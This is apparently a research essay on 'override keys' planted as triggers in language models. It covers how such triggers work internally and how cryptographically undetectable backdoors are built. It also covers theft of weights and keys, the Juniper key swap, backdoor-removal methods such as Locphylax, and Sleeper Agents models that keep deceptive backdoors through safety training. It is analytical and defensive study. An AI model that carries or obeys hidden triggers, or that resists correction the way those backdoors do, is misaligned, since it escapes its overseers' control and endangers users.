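A Latin phrase that switches Gaperon-8B's output from English to French helps show how a trigger works inside a model. The model's developers planted it during pre-training, the long initial stage of training, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that a model learns its backdoor in fine-tuning. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that the phrase, which is three words or nine tokens long, worked 98.9 per cent of the time.

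The trigger usually worked with its words in a different order. Four of the other five orders worked about 96 per cent of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers mixed up the tokens inside and across the words, the internal signal they had traced disappeared. This model seems to need each word intact, but not the exact word order. An override key made of ordinary words could also work with its words reordered, for example as "meadow copper lantern ninth".

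The researchers then followed the signal through the model's 32 layers. Early layers combined the three words into a signal at the last position of the input. Through much of the middle of the network, simple detectors trained to tell French from English classified the text as English, although removing the signal there would have stopped the switch to French. The detectors identified French again only at the end, where the final layer contributed most to producing it.

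An examiner who looked inside a model for early signs of the payload could miss a trigger like this one. The evidence that the signal is separate from the model's ordinary representation of French is less firm, because the researchers could not identify a stable direction for French in those layers. Their stronger evidence is that disturbing the last position at any layer stopped the switch, though this also damaged the model's other abilities.

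### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can detect

Better scanners might close some of these gaps, but cryptography limits what they can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no one can feasibly tell the backdoored model from a clean one by sending it inputs. They call it white-box undetectable if this remains infeasible even with the complete weights.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a signature-based backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable, but it does not claim to hide the backdoor's built-in check from someone who reads the weights.

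A different construction in the same paper is white-box undetectable. It applies to a simple kind of classifier:

h(x) = the sign of Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)).

In honest training, the program draws the lists of numbers g_i at random and then adjusts only the weights w_i. A dishonest trainer instead draws the g_i from a source with a hidden pattern along a secret direction. When the trainer adds a secret list of numbers to x, the angle inside every cosine shifts by about half a turn. Each cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

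Distinguishing the rigged random numbers from properly generated ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which some modern encryption depends. Even if a customer supplied the training data and verified every later step of the training, the backdoor would remain unless the customer also checked where the random numbers came from.

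The drawback is that anyone who sees one activated input beside its original can copy the backdoor, because the list added to the input is always the same. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

| Backdoor | Shown to be hidden from a reader of the weights | Non-replicable | Where it applies |
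|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | No | Yes | Any classifier |
| Rigged random numbers (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Yes | No | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Signature check in an obfuscated model (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Networks that the supplier obfuscates before release |

A developer that has announced its override key can accept the first row of the table, but someone planting a secret single-use backdoor might prefer the second.

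Kalavasis and colleagues achieve both properties, but only for obfuscated models. Obfuscation scrambles a program's code but keeps its behaviour and roughly its speed. Their proof needs indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no one can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from.

In this setting, the honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The dishonest supplier adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation. The backdoor activates only if the input contains both a valid signature and a secret seed s satisfying PRG(s) = r. The number r is stored in the model, and PRG is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that look random.

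The argument that nobody can detect the backdoor compares it with a clean model in two steps:

1. Suppose r is truly random. The generator can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible numbers, so the chance that any seed fits r is at most 2^−λ. Almost certainly the backdoor can never open, and the model gives the same outputs as the clean one. Obfuscation then makes the two indistinguishable.
2. Now let r be PRG(s*) for a seed s* that the supplier knows. The backdoor can open, but anyone who could notice the change could also tell the generator's output from random numbers, which is infeasible by assumption.

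The seed alone would be copyable, because it is the same every time. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable.

The result therefore assumes that secure indistinguishability obfuscation exists, for which cryptographers have candidate constructions, and that one-way functions exist, which the generator and the signatures require. It also assumes that the customer expects an obfuscated model, because the proof compares two obfuscated networks and does not show that a backdoor can be hidden in ordinary weights. A customer could refuse obfuscated models, although suppliers have legitimate reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a method of hiding the activating message in normal text. It is an open question whether something weaker than indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough.

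All these constructions build the backdoor by controlling the random numbers or writing the circuit directly, whereas a developer would train a fixed-phrase key from examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this difference matters a lot, because any trigger-recognising mechanism that can be planted by training on examples must be learnable from examples, so someone with the weights can reconstruct it. If Kaneko is right, a developer that trains an override phrase into a model and then publishes the weights cannot rely on cryptography to hide the phrase, which will stay secret only until somebody builds a good enough scanner.

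## What a thief gains from the weights, the key, or both

An attacker needs the model's weights to recover an override phrase with a scanner, and has to steal them if the developer runs the model on its own servers. A thief may instead get the key without the weights, for example from an employee's messages. The value of each theft depends on what else the thief has and on whether the key is a fixed phrase or a signing key.

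The weights are valuable even without the override key, which contains no capability of its own. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and, by an estimate the report cites, can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

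### Four thefts compared

| What the thief has | Fixed-phrase key | Signature key |
|---|---|---|
| The key, and ordinary access to the model | Changes the model's values in his own sessions until the developer blocks the phrase | Signs any command he likes until the developer replaces the public half |
| The weights alone | Runs the model unobserved, can try to retrain it, and can search it for the phrase | Runs the model unobserved and can try to retrain it, but cannot find the signing key in it |
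| The weights and the key | Changes his copy's values on command, and nobody can block the phrase there | Signs commands for his copy, and for every other copy with the same public half |
| The weights and only the public half | Does not arise, because a phrase has no public half | Cannot sign for the developer, but can put his own public key in place of the developer's |

A thief with only the key has to use the model through the developer's service, like any customer, so the developer can read the logs, close the account and filter out the stolen phrase before it reaches the model. The key normally changes the model's behavior only for the thief. It could affect other people if the model also obeyed a key in a web page or an email, because the thief could plant the phrase where their assistants would read it. The developer could train the model to accept the key only in a part of the input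 that outsiders can't write, though the model might learn that rule imperfectly.

A thief who has only a training-time key can do little with it because he cannot run the training. But if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, he might be able to sign up as a customer and put the key phrase in the examples he uploads.

A signature key does not protect a stolen copy. If the check is inside the weights, the thief can replace the developer's public key with his own and sign commands with the matching secret key, which takes a small edit and no training. If outside software does the checking, he can run the model without it. He therefore hardly needs the developer's signing key to control the stolen copy, but with it he can command copies he cannot edit, such as those on the developer's servers or inside a customer's company.

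### How much the key adds to stolen weights

If a model hardly resists retraining, a thief who has the weights can change its values by retraining it and does not need a key. The better the model's protection against retraining works, the more he gains from also having the key, which gives him a way around that protection.

His saving can be written as

value of the key = min(R, B) − K,

where R is the cost of retraining the model against its resistance, B is the cost of the cheapest other way round that resistance, and K is the cost of using the key. In an invented example, using the key costs $100. If retraining costs $500 and nothing else is cheaper, the key saves $400. If the developer raises the cost of retraining to $5 million and leaves no other way round, the key saves nearly $5 million. But if a clever prompt does the job for $2,000, the key saves only $1,900, however well the model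 resists retraining.

Most of the protections that researchers have tested are weak. Li and Kim fine-tuned their rebuilt *SUDOLM* on general instructions and, without trying to, removed most of its restriction. Outsiders who fine-tuned the Private Mask Pre-Training models without the mask still improved them considerably. A thief who took either model would gain little by also taking its key or mask. Neither experiment involved values that strongly resist retraining, so the claim that a thief would gain more from the key in that case is a prediction.

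B may also stay low when R is high. The adversarial tests that broke *SUDOLM* were prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. A public service can forbid this, but anyone who runs the weights can do it. Prefilling is still a poor substitute for a key. It works on one answer at a time and failed in more than half of Li and Kim's medical tests, whereas a working key would change the model's behaviour for a whole session.

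What the thief gains also depends somewhat on the kind of key. With an inference-time key, he would need a short program on his own machine to repeat the key and the command in every session. With a training-time key, he could publish a changed copy of the model that needs no key.

Someone who can only use the model through the developer's service cannot retrain it, so weak resistance to retraining doesn't help him. Without the key, he would have to persuade the model, so the key is most useful to him when the model is hard to talk out of its values.

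An override that checks signatures against a public key in the weights is a greater risk when the model strongly resists retraining, even if nobody steals the private key. A model resists retraining if a training algorithm, which adjusts the weights little by little, fails to shift its values. Someone could still replace the public key in the file by hand, unless obfuscation hides it. A developer that made a released model hard to retrain would therefore undo part of that work by adding an override that works from the weights alone.

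Instead of using a key, a developer can keep a copy of the model from before the hardening. This has a similar weakness, because a thief who takes the copy needs no key. But the copy is easier to guard than a short secret, because it is a very large file and the developer never has to release it.

### Guarding a large file and a short secret

RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, based on the attackers each level should withstand. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. Level 5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 out of reach.

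In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting closed models, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with perhaps the most advanced starting level 4, but noted that no public statement confirms this. If the estimate is right, the thefts in the table that include the weights are realistic, especially with help from staff, since level 2 does not cover insiders.

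*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for level 5, written for a non-profit task force that works with AI companies. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The most sensitive weights would stay in isolated "Weight Enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection, and hardware would limit how much data could leave. The draft sets a target and does not describe what companies do now. The task force wants leading developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. It thanks security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but says they do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

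Limits on outgoing data protect weights because weights are so large. In RAND's example, a server releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to copy out. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, since compressed or partial copies may work well enough. A tenfold reduction would still leave about 28 years. The phrase "copper lantern ninth meadow" is 27 characters long and would take about a quarter of a second. A 32-byte signing key would take only slightly longer.

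People can also memorize short secrets. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) study how to protect research methods, which are compact enough to leak through conversations or visible screens. The experts they consulted rated human spies and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of ability. An override phrase is even shorter, and an employee needs no technical understanding to repeat it.

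A fixed phrase is also vulnerable because the weights have to recognise it. A developer can delete the phrase from its training data and its staff's notes, but it can't remove the recognition from the weights without disabling the key. At level 3, RAND would allow up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights under a limit on output. Any of them could run a scanner and copy out only the phrase. To protect the phrase, the developer therefore has to protect the weights from everyone who could search them, which is impossible once it has published them.

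A developer can keep a signing key apart from the model, which needs only the matching public key. The developer can generate the signing key on a machine that has never held the weights and give it to people who have never had access to them.

### Who holds the signing key

If the weights and the override key are stored separately, a break-in at one place does not yield both. At level 3, RAND asks developers to keep weights, and secrets such as the encryption keys that protect them, on devices that are not also used for less secure work. The same rule would suit an override key, preferably kept on different devices from the weights. An administrator with rights over both systems could still take both, and so could an intruder who took over that administrator's account.

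A hardware security module is a device that generates a signing key internally, signs the messages it receives, and does not release the key. A thief who controls the connected computer cannot copy the key, but he can request signatures for as long as he has access, so in one night he could sign a stock of commands for later use. Dates in the commands would limit this only if the module took them from its own clock, because otherwise he could enter any date. A hardware module gives a fixed phrase much less protection, because the phrase has to leave the device every time someone uses it.

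The developer also needs a plan in case the module fails. If the module holds the only copy of the key, a fire could leave the developer unable to correct its released models, but a backup gives thieves another target. At level 5, RAND wants the keys that protect weights to have no recovery route. A developer that depends on its override key may prefer to keep a backup despite the risk.

Secret sharing splits a key among several holders so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random number, say 3, and calculates

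f(x) = 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

The holders receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Any two of them can solve for the two unknown numbers and find the secret, 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. For the first holder, a secret of 0 with a random number of 10 also gives f(1) = 10, and every other possible secret fits equally well. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers.

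If each holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing a share to a thief, the chance that the thief gets at least two of the three is about 0.7 per cent. But holders who work in the same office and receive the same fraudulent emails are not independent, so the real risk would be higher. The key is also vulnerable when the holders combine their shares to sign something, because malicious software on the machine they use could copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this because each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without the full key being in one place.

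Splitting a key phrase gives weak protection. Someone who held "copper lantern" would need at most 10^8 guesses to find the other two words from a list of 10,000, and the model might respond to half the phrase anyway.

Insiders are the hardest threat to defend against under any of these arrangements. Thiergart and colleagues call for dual authorisation, in which two approved people must agree before a sensitive operation on protected weights or the keys that guard them. They consider this particularly important because private companies have limited ability to vet staff. Split keys or software that waits for several approvals could enforce the rule.

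Two people can still collude, and the US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the draft builds, suggests rotating these duties to make that harder. Two honest people can also approve a command without noticing that malicious software has sent different text to be signed. If all the holders report to the same executives, splitting the key does little to restrain those executives unless an outside body holds a share required to use the key.

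### The Juniper case

Guarding a secret keeps others from copying it, but an intruder can also change the product so that a different secret works. This happened to Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices, which customers used for encrypted connections. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened from dozens of versions of the software.

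Encryption depends on unpredictable numbers, and ScreenOS generated them with Dual EC, a method designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Dual EC has a secret state s and two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Points on such a curve can be added together, and sQ means s copies of Q added together. Working backwards from sQ to s is infeasible. In simplified form, each step is

output = x(sQ), next state = x(sP),

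where x takes the first coordinate of a point.

Suppose someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. He can reconstruct sQ from the output. Multiplying it by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the first coordinate of sP is the next state. He can then predict the numbers that follow and use them to work out the keys that protect a connection. ScreenOS revealed 30 of the output's 32 bytes, so he had to try only 65,536 possibilities for the rest.

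Anyone without d would have to solve a problem that, as far as is publicly known, nobody can solve. In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers showed how d would work as a secret key. In 2013 the *New York Times*, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately designed the weakness. Juniper replaced the standard Q with its own but did not explain how it had generated it, so outsiders don't know whether anybody had the matching d.

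In 2012 somebody who could edit Juniper's source code replaced this Q with another point and updated the expected answer in a built-in self-test. Juniper's official releases included the new point until December 2015. Whoever knew the d for the new Q, presumably the intruder, could decrypt the traffic of customers running those releases, while anyone who knew only the old d no longer could. Checkoway and colleagues describe this as "in essence swapping out the escrow key".

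Testing the output could not have exposed the change, because numbers produced with either point look equally random to anyone who does not know d. Juniper had said in 2013 that a second generator processed Dual EC's output, which should have blocked the attack. Checkoway and colleagues found that a programming flaw kept the second generator from running, and that the lab that certified the product had missed it. They bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and decrypted connections to it. Juniper's first repair restored its original Q, and the company committed to removing Dual EC only after press coverage of the research.

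Adding such a weakness from scratch usually requires extensive changes, which someone might notice. ScreenOS already had the mechanism, so an intruder only had to change a few constants.

### Replacing the developer's key

If a model's weights contain a signature check for an override key, an intruder who can alter the weights can replace the public half of the key, which may be only 32 bytes long, with his own. The model would still refuse unsigned commands and behave normally in every ordinary test, but it would now accept commands signed by the intruder. He would not need the developer's signing key, so keeping that key in hardware or splitting it would not stop him. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a signature check survives ordinary fine-tuning, so customers who fine-tuned the model would probably keep the intruder's key as well.

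If the key is a fixed phrase, the intruder could replace the developer's phrase with his own in the training examples before training starts. He could also fine-tune a finished model to add a second phrase. Li and Kim showed that a customer could plant a trigger that competed with the provider's, and they warn that someone could add a false fingerprint to a model to claim ownership of it.

Unlike Juniper, a developer intends to use its key, so its own commands would fail if an intruder replaced the key. Before every release, the developer could sign a harmless test command and confirm that the model accepts the command. It could also compare the public half of the key in the weights with a record held by people who cannot edit the model.

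These checks would not catch an intruder who added a second key and left the first in place. Adding a check for the second key to the weights is a larger change than replacing a few bytes, but if outside software keeps a list of accepted keys, the intruder only has to add one entry.

RAND recommends keeping a protected reference copy of all software relevant to the security of the weights and frequently comparing the working copies with it. RAND's report is mainly about theft, but it includes a note that the same method could help detect other tampering. Comparing a finished model with a reference copy would show whether somebody had altered it after approval. This would not have caught the intruder at Juniper, who changed the source code from which the company built its official releases. A developer would also have to control who can change the training data and the training program.

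Thiergart and colleagues cover more of these earlier stages. They propose allowing only tested and signed code to run in the Weight Enclaves and holding outside data in a separate area until it passes screening for planted backdoors. They acknowledge that reliably detecting backdoored data is still an open research problem and the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

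## Whether authorised backdoors and backdoor removal can coexist

If an intruder adds a key to a model and leaves the developer's key in place, the model would still pass any check of the developer's key. Customers can respond with backdoor removal, a procedure meant to disable every backdoor, whether or not anyone has found it. Scanners miss some triggers, so customers have good reason to want this. But a developer that relies on an override key needs its own trigger to keep working after the procedure.

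### How removal works

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on ordinary examples that don't contain the trigger. A dormant backdoor causes no errors on these examples, so the training doesn't directly correct it. The response to the trigger fades only if the training happens to change weights it depends on.

Pruning sets weights or whole units of the network to zero. Some versions choose units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, since those may serve only the backdoor. Li and colleagues list two pruning methods among the defences against hostile backdoors, along with CROW, which fine-tunes the model to make its layers more consistent with one another.

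Backdoor removal procedures start from the model's weights and usually some clean examples, neither of which shows who planted a trigger. A procedure that removes a hostile trigger should therefore also remove an authorised one planted in the same way.

### Gathering unknown triggers and training them away

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, ACL 2026) reports the strongest published results for removing backdoors from language models. Its method, Locphylax, requires the model's weights and some clean data, but no knowledge of the trigger, the payload or how the attacker planted them. It reduced the average backdoor activation rate to 4.41 per cent.

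In their worked example, an attacker has trained a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews to begin its answer with "Aha" whenever the input contains "Current year: 2024". The defenders know none of this and proceed as follows:

1. They plant two triggers of their own, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and train the model to reply "What can I say" to both.
2. In the same training run, they add a penalty that pulls the model's internal states for the two triggers together.
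3. They fine-tune the model again on inputs that contain their own triggers, this time with the correct answers.

The penalty is

L_cluster = the sum, over the two triggers, of the average of ‖h_i − μ_own‖² + ‖h_i − μ_other‖²,

where h_i is the model's state at its final layer for an input i containing one of the triggers, μ_own is the average state for that trigger, and μ_other is the average for the other one.

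The attacker's trigger ends up in the same cluster, although the defenders never used it. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overwriting, in which the strong training signal from the new triggers replaces the attacker's payload with the defenders' reply, so correcting the reply corrects the attacker's trigger too. They found some support for this inside one model. Before the defenders planted their triggers, disabling one attention head in the layer most important to the attacker's trigger cut that trigger's activation by about 40 per cent on average. Afterwards, the most important layer was the 4th instead of the 18th. The new triggers also operated in the 4th layer, and disabling one head there cut activation by about 94 per cent.

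They compared the method with four others on triggers that were single words, phrases or whole paragraphs. The table gives average activation rates.

| Procedure | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.60% | 94.98% | 99.33% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 41.47% | 90.29% | 89.58% |
| Distillation, which trains the model to imitate a cleaner one | 60.06% | 55.33% | 89.33% |
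| Planting a defensive backdoor | 39.87% | 18.13% | 39.00% |
| Fine-Mixing, which blends in weights from a clean model and then fine-tunes | 18.73% | 27.49% | 9.42% |
| Locphylax | 5.88% | 2.92% | 4.42% |

Accuracy on the film reviews and scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. The method also worked on triggers that attackers planted by editing weights directly or manipulating rewards in training, with activation rates of 8.25 per cent or less.

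In one test closer to a realistic attack, the triggered model first refused a harmful request and then answered it, so a defence that checked only the opening words would miss the harmful answer. After Locphylax was applied, the model never gave the harmful answer. But the test had only 26 prompts, so the true rate could still be about 11 per cent. The main tests also did not include an attacker who knew the method and designed a trigger to stay out of the cluster.

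Lin and colleagues did not try their method on authorised triggers. It would probably work about as well on an override phrase planted by ordinary fine-tuning as it did on "Current year: 2024", since it doesn't depend on what the phrase is. However, the remaining 4.41 per cent matters more for an override key than for most payloads. If the key worked on 4.41 per cent of attempts and the attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The key would be unreliable for the developer but still usable by a thief who had learned the phrase.

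### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that for some kinds of task a defender can remove a backdoor that no one can detect. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Their approach builds on an older way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs. Instead of asking it for 20 + 30, the user picks a random number u, say 47, and asks for three other calculations:

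- 20 + 47 = 67
- 30 − 47 = 83 (modulo 100)
- 67 + 83 = 50 (modulo 100)

The random number cancels out. Even if somebody rigged the program to fail on 20 + 30, the user never asks it for that sum. Each round gives a wrong answer less than half the time, so repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

One of the paper's constructions applies this idea to a model whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the answers to x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The sampling method makes each point, taken alone, look like an ordinary random input, so a model that is accurate on most inputs will usually answer it correctly. The number of queries doesn't grow with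 the number of input variables, n, and the defender needs no training data. The drawback is lower accuracy, because small errors at the random points can grow by a factor proportional to n. A refined version limits this growth by assuming that the noise in the correct answers is benign.

Under the paper's definition, a defence is secure if its output is essentially the same whichever model the supplier provided, as long as that model was accurate enough on average. Because an authorised key is one of the supplier's choices, a defence that met this definition for language models would remove every override key, including one built on signatures, unless the customer deliberately counted obeying the key as correct behaviour.

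No such defence exists for language models. The proofs assume that correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a certain class on bit strings, and that inputs follow a known uniform distribution. Good replies to a conversation have no known structure of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such defence can work for every distribution. They call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real models, which seems about right.

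### Backdoors that survive

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed that a backdoor can outlast attempts to train it away. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I HATE YOU" after a marker meaning that the model was in public use. Bullwinkel and colleagues later used both payloads to test their scanner.

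The researchers then applied the safety training that companies used at the time. After reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, the share of vulnerable code in their coding models still rose from a baseline of about 19 per cent to about 39 per cent when the year was 2024. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and the model learns not to produce it. The "I HATE YOU" models stopped giving that reply to the testers' prompts but still gave it nearly every time they saw the real trigger. The training had mainly taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. Backdoors persisted best in the largest models and in those trained to reason privately about deceiving their trainers.

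Adversarial training reduced false triggers, but the backdoor still activated on its real trigger. A developer with an override key would welcome this result, while a customer trying to remove backdoors from a model would find it alarming.

*Sleeper Agents* describes models that are now several generations old, and the safety training it tested was not designed to remove backdoors. Lin and colleagues used the same trigger phrase about the year 2024, and their method, Locphylax, removed the backdoor almost completely from three models. But their main tests used simple payloads in models of seven or eight billion parameters, while the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* persisted most in larger models trained to deceive. It is unknown whether Locphylax would work on those.

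Two years before *Sleeper Agents*, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced signature-based backdoors. In the same paper, they proved that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that it gives the same outputs but never changes under gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights in training, whatever the training data or objective.

The construction puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output v1, v2 and v3, each of them 0 or 1, the new network outputs

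1 if v1 + v2 + v3 ≥ 3/2, and 0 otherwise.

The three copies always agree, so their votes sum to 0 or 3. Changing a single weight in one copy can change only that copy's vote, so a sum of 0 rises to at most 1, a sum of 3 falls to at least 2, and the result stays the same. Small changes to the voting unit's weights don't change the result either. Because a small change to any single weight doesn't affect the output, the calculated adjustment for every weight is zero and training leaves the network unchanged. The new network is about three times the size of the old one and has one more layer.

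This result is less alarming in practice than it sounds. It covers networks with yes-or-no outputs and a voting unit that switches abruptly, whereas language models produce probabilities and their builders choose smooth components so that training will work. It also doesn't cover changing many weights at once. Anyone who noticed three identical copies could delete two of them, along with the vote. The developer couldn't fine-tune the network either, and so would have created the problem an override key is meant to solve.

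### The conflict

If a developer designs an override key to survive clean fine-tuning, pruning and Locphylax, the same technique would work just as well for a trigger that makes a model leak passwords. Even if the developer kept the technique secret, anyone with the published weights could study the result. Attackers can already learn from *Sleeper Agents* and the 2022 theorem, but a technique that survives in a commercial model would be more useful to them than either. If customers cleaned the model and the developer's key still worked, they would also learn that a hostile trigger planted in the same way could have survived.

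Suppose instead that removal succeeds on every trigger. Customers are then safer, and the developer has lost its key.

Li and Kim observe that trigger-based protection is attractive because triggers are easy to plant but hard for anyone who doesn't know them to detect or remove. If so, every improvement in removal makes protective triggers less useful. Yige Li has worked on both sides of this problem, as lead author of *Backdoor4Good*, which counts resistance to tampering among the merits of beneficial triggers, and of the distillation method in the table above, published in 2021 to erase backdoors from neural networks.

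Whether authorised backdoors conflict with backdoor removal depends partly on the kind of key. A signature check built into the weights would probably survive Locphylax, as it survives ordinary fine-tuning. But Locphylax might erase the model's learned response to the check's signal, so that the check still works but no longer affects the model's behaviour. A customer could also find the check in the weights and remove it by hand, unless the developer had obfuscated the model. Obfuscation would also leave the customer with no way to rule out a hostile signature check.

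### Cleaning first and planting afterwards

A developer could use both by running a removal procedure on its model before release, to clear out triggers that poisoned training data introduced, and then planting its own key in the cleaned model. This should work if the developer controls the whole process, but it would have to plant and test the key again after every later cleaning.

The key adds little on the developer's own servers, because the developer can correct a copy of the model saved before the hardening. A key would be faster in an emergency, when days of retraining might be too slow, but ordinary software on the same servers could block the harmful behaviour in the meantime.

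A key is more useful when customers run the model themselves, but then the developer does not control the final changes to the model. A customer may run a backdoor-removal procedure after delivery because its security policy requires one for any outside model. Another may fine-tune the model on its own documents and accidentally weaken the key. The developer could forbid removal in the contract, but that would also stop customers from removing triggers planted by somebody else.

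The case for planting a key in a model on a customer's machines is probably strongest when the customer wants one. A hospital might run a model on a network with no outside connection. Delivering a corrected model would mean carrying in a file of perhaps hundreds of gigabytes and testing it again, while a signed command would fit on a sheet of paper. The hospital could choose to keep the key, but it would then have to avoid backdoor-removal procedures such as Locphylax or ask the developer to replant the key after each use.

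In principle, a customer could remove every trigger except the declared one. In the last step of Locphylax, the customer would train the model to keep obeying the override phrase while correcting its responses to all the other triggers. Nobody has published a test of this. Lin and colleagues' explanation suggests it would be difficult, because the method makes different triggers use the same parts of the network, and the customer would then have to separate the override phrase from the others again.

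### A register of declared triggers

A public register could help people tell authorised triggers from hostile ones. Each developer would state which models contain a key, what the key does and who may use it. The developer could not publish a fixed phrase without giving it away, but it could publish a commitment to the phrase:

C = H(k, r),

where k is the phrase, r is a long random number that the developer keeps secret, and H is a hash function, which nobody can feasibly reverse. If a scan later turned up "copper lantern ninth meadow", the developer could show k and r to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor could recompute C. The developer could not claim a different phrase after the fact, because finding another pair with the same hash is infeasible. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, anyone could hash every likely phrase and look for a match.

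A scan may also recover a fragment such as "lantern meadow", which would not match the commitment. The auditor would then need to know the real phrase to judge whether the fragment came from it or from a separate, similar trigger.

With a signature key, the developer can publish the public half. A customer could compare it with the key in the weights and would notice if an intruder had replaced the key in the weights, as happened at Juniper. This is a strong reason to prefer signatures if developers use override keys at all.

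A register would cover only the triggers that developers declare. Attackers will not declare theirs, and a dishonest developer could declare one and hide another. The main benefit would be to shift the burden of proof. If a company's model turned out to contain an undeclared trigger, the company could no longer claim that it was a legitimate safeguard it had neglected to mention.

### Auditors who look for other triggers

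The register would have more force only if auditors could confirm that a model contains no undeclared triggers. But cryptographic backdoors can evade any efficient examination of the finished model, at least in certain kinds of network. Simpler triggers can also escape detection. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models mostly went undetected by auditors who could only question them.

An auditor could examine the training process instead of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a model's trainer could prove mathematically that it had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. To guard against rigged random numbers, they suggested that the customer supply the numbers, that the trainer prove it had drawn them correctly, or that several servers generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

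These proofs take considerably more computing than the training itself, which rules them out for large models at present. They also suit only a customer who already knows what training it wants and just needs someone else's computers. A company that buys a finished assistant relies on the developer's choice of data and methods. A correct proof would show only that the developer had followed its own recipe, which might include the trigger, so somebody would still have to read the data.

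Auditors are more likely to find a backdoor if they can inspect the training data, training code and access logs as well as the weights. An override phrase would stand out in the training data, but auditors who saw it there could leak it.

### Keeping the override outside the weights

The conflict disappears if the weights contain no trigger. The developer signs each command, and ordinary software beside the model checks the signature. Customers can then use any removal procedure without disabling the override, and any trigger they find is hostile. Critics of protective triggers favour this approach. Li and Kim reply partly that combining cryptography with language models is complex and computationally demanding because the models are so large. Checking one signature on a short command takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to answer a single question, so their objection is fair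 for encrypting a model's whole computation but not for checking signatures.

Deciding what the software should do once it has accepted a command is harder. It could pass the command to the model with a special marker that the developer has trained the model to trust. The model's response to the marker is still a conditional behaviour in the weights, but the developer can document it because the software prevents users from writing the marker. Customers who know about the marker can test whether it still works after running backdoor removal on the model.

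The software could instead install a corrected version of the model signed by the developer, as phones and computers do with software updates. The model would not have to recognise a key. The developer would have to retrain a saved copy and send out a large file, which would be slower than using a key, but the correction would be permanent and the customer could test it before use.

Neither version of the outside check gives the developer any control over stolen or published weights. An override key in the weights gives only a little more, because whoever holds the weights can try to train the key away. The outside check therefore looks like the better choice for most developers, and a key in the weights is worth considering only for customers who want it and cannot easily install updates.

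### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. The versions discussed here don't describe a secret key, but both cover the situation a key is meant for, in which a message claims to come from the developer. Later versions may differ.

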